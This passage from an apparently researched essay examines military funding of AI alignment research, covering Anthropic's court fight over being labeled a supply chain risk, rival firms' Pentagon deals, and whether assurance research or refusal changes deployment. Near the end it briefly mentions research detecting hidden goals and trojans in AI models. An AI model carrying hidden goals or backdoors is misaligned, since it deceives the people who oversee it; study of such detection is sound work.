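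The majority's reasoning could affect alignment research well beyond this contract. A developer who openly trained a model to refuse certain military orders might count as a supply chain risk, even if the refusals worked exactly as the developer described. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant to cover deceptive sabotage, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the government's demands and risking being labeled a supply chain risk.

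On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and 17 former officials supported the request (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). On November 20, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court does not appear to have decided by early December, so the second designation remains in force.

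### How other companies responded

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reported. xAI also accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

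The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google, who signed in a personal capacity. Four technology trade associations, former military leaders and Catholic theologians also supported the company. Thayer filed the only outside brief listed for the government.

*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and expected to move the rest by the end of the month. By then, the June memorandum's limits on suppliers also applied.

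### Does assurance lead to more deployment?

Critics of defense funding often assume that the military will use a system more if it is more trustworthy, and DARPA hopes it will. Widder and colleagues point out that DARPA's 2022 call for ANSR, a program that combines neural networks with explicit rules, described trust as "key to DoD's success in adoption of autonomy".

If better assurance leads commanders to use a system more, the added use can cancel the benefit. Suppose a drone flies 1,000 missions a year and makes a serious mistake on 2% of them, or 20 missions. Research then cuts the rate to 1%. If commanders respond by flying 1,500 missions, there will be 15 mistakes, but if they fly 3,000, there will be 30. The research reduces the number of mistakes only if the number of missions less than doubles.

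Evidence also suggests that the Pentagon deploys AI without waiting for assurance. In 2017 and 2018, it warned in some funding calls of deep learning's "crippling fragility", and in several it prohibited researchers from using the technique. A few years later, its calls still described serious flaws but treated military AI as inevitable. The Pentagon has also set a 30-day target for new models and cut operational testing. Withholding assurance research would therefore probably not slow deployment much.

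Anthropic refused to let Claude be used in autonomous weapons mainly because it wasn't reliable enough, so successful assurance research would remove the company's main objection. Its objection to mass surveillance would remain, because a perfectly reliable model could make surveillance worse.

A count of mistakes also leaves out the effects of a weapon that works as intended. Someone who thinks the military's missions are generally justified will see a more effective weapon as a benefit and a pacifist will see it as a harm, a disagreement that more evidence about AI won't settle.

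### Do funders steer the research?

Funders influence which questions researchers study. The Pentagon advertises one fellowship as supporting "blue sky" research but requires the work to relate to long-term national security needs. In 2016, the fellowship's neuroscience topic included helping soldiers cope with sleep loss and recover from brain injuries. Later versions focused mostly on how the brain could inspire better AI.

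Universities also influence the Pentagon, whose calls for proposals often include techniques that have recently become popular in academia. Widder and colleagues studied what the Pentagon asked for, not the grants it made or the papers that followed. They chose documents for close reading and describe their findings as indicative, so the study can't show how often military money changes a researcher's conclusions.

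Their own paper is a small piece of evidence that it doesn't always do so. Gururaja acknowledged that military funding partly supported his other work. He was then at Carnegie Mellon, which received 42% of its research funding from the Defense Department. TrojAI's published failures are further evidence.

Prospective AICRAFT applicants asked who would own the code, what they would have to do before publishing, and whether reviewers cared more about today's language models or future superhuman systems. AE Studio replied that it chose the projects itself and didn't limit their approach or scope. But it was to recommend the most promising pilots to DARPA for an extension, so DARPA could still influence which ideas continued.

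### Does refusing change anything?

The Maven and Claude cases both suggest that the military can replace a supplier that refuses. But replacing Claude took at least seven months, and the loss seems to have mattered to the government. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic's cooperation, and Michael kept negotiating after the designation. Anthropic's refusal also started a public argument about surveillance and autonomous weapons that quiet acceptance would have avoided.

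An individual researcher has less leverage than a company with one of the best models. AICRAFT planned to fund six projects, so if one successful applicant withdrew, AE Studio could offer the place to someone else. The program would then lose the difference in value between the two projects. A coordinated refusal by most alignment researchers would have a larger effect, but it would also cause the problem that AICRAFT's supporters warn about.

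The military can use published research no matter who funds it. If a philanthropist pays for an open-source tool that detects hidden goals in AI models, the Pentagon can download it like anyone else. Refusing a defense grant therefore prevents military use only when the research would not happen without the grant, or when it requires classified data or access that few people have.

Researchers could instead set conditions for accepting the money, as Anthropic did. Its limits on the use of Claude lasted until the customer objected, and it had no technical way to enforce them. A right to publish is easier to protect than a limit on use, because the funder can't take back a paper once it is public.
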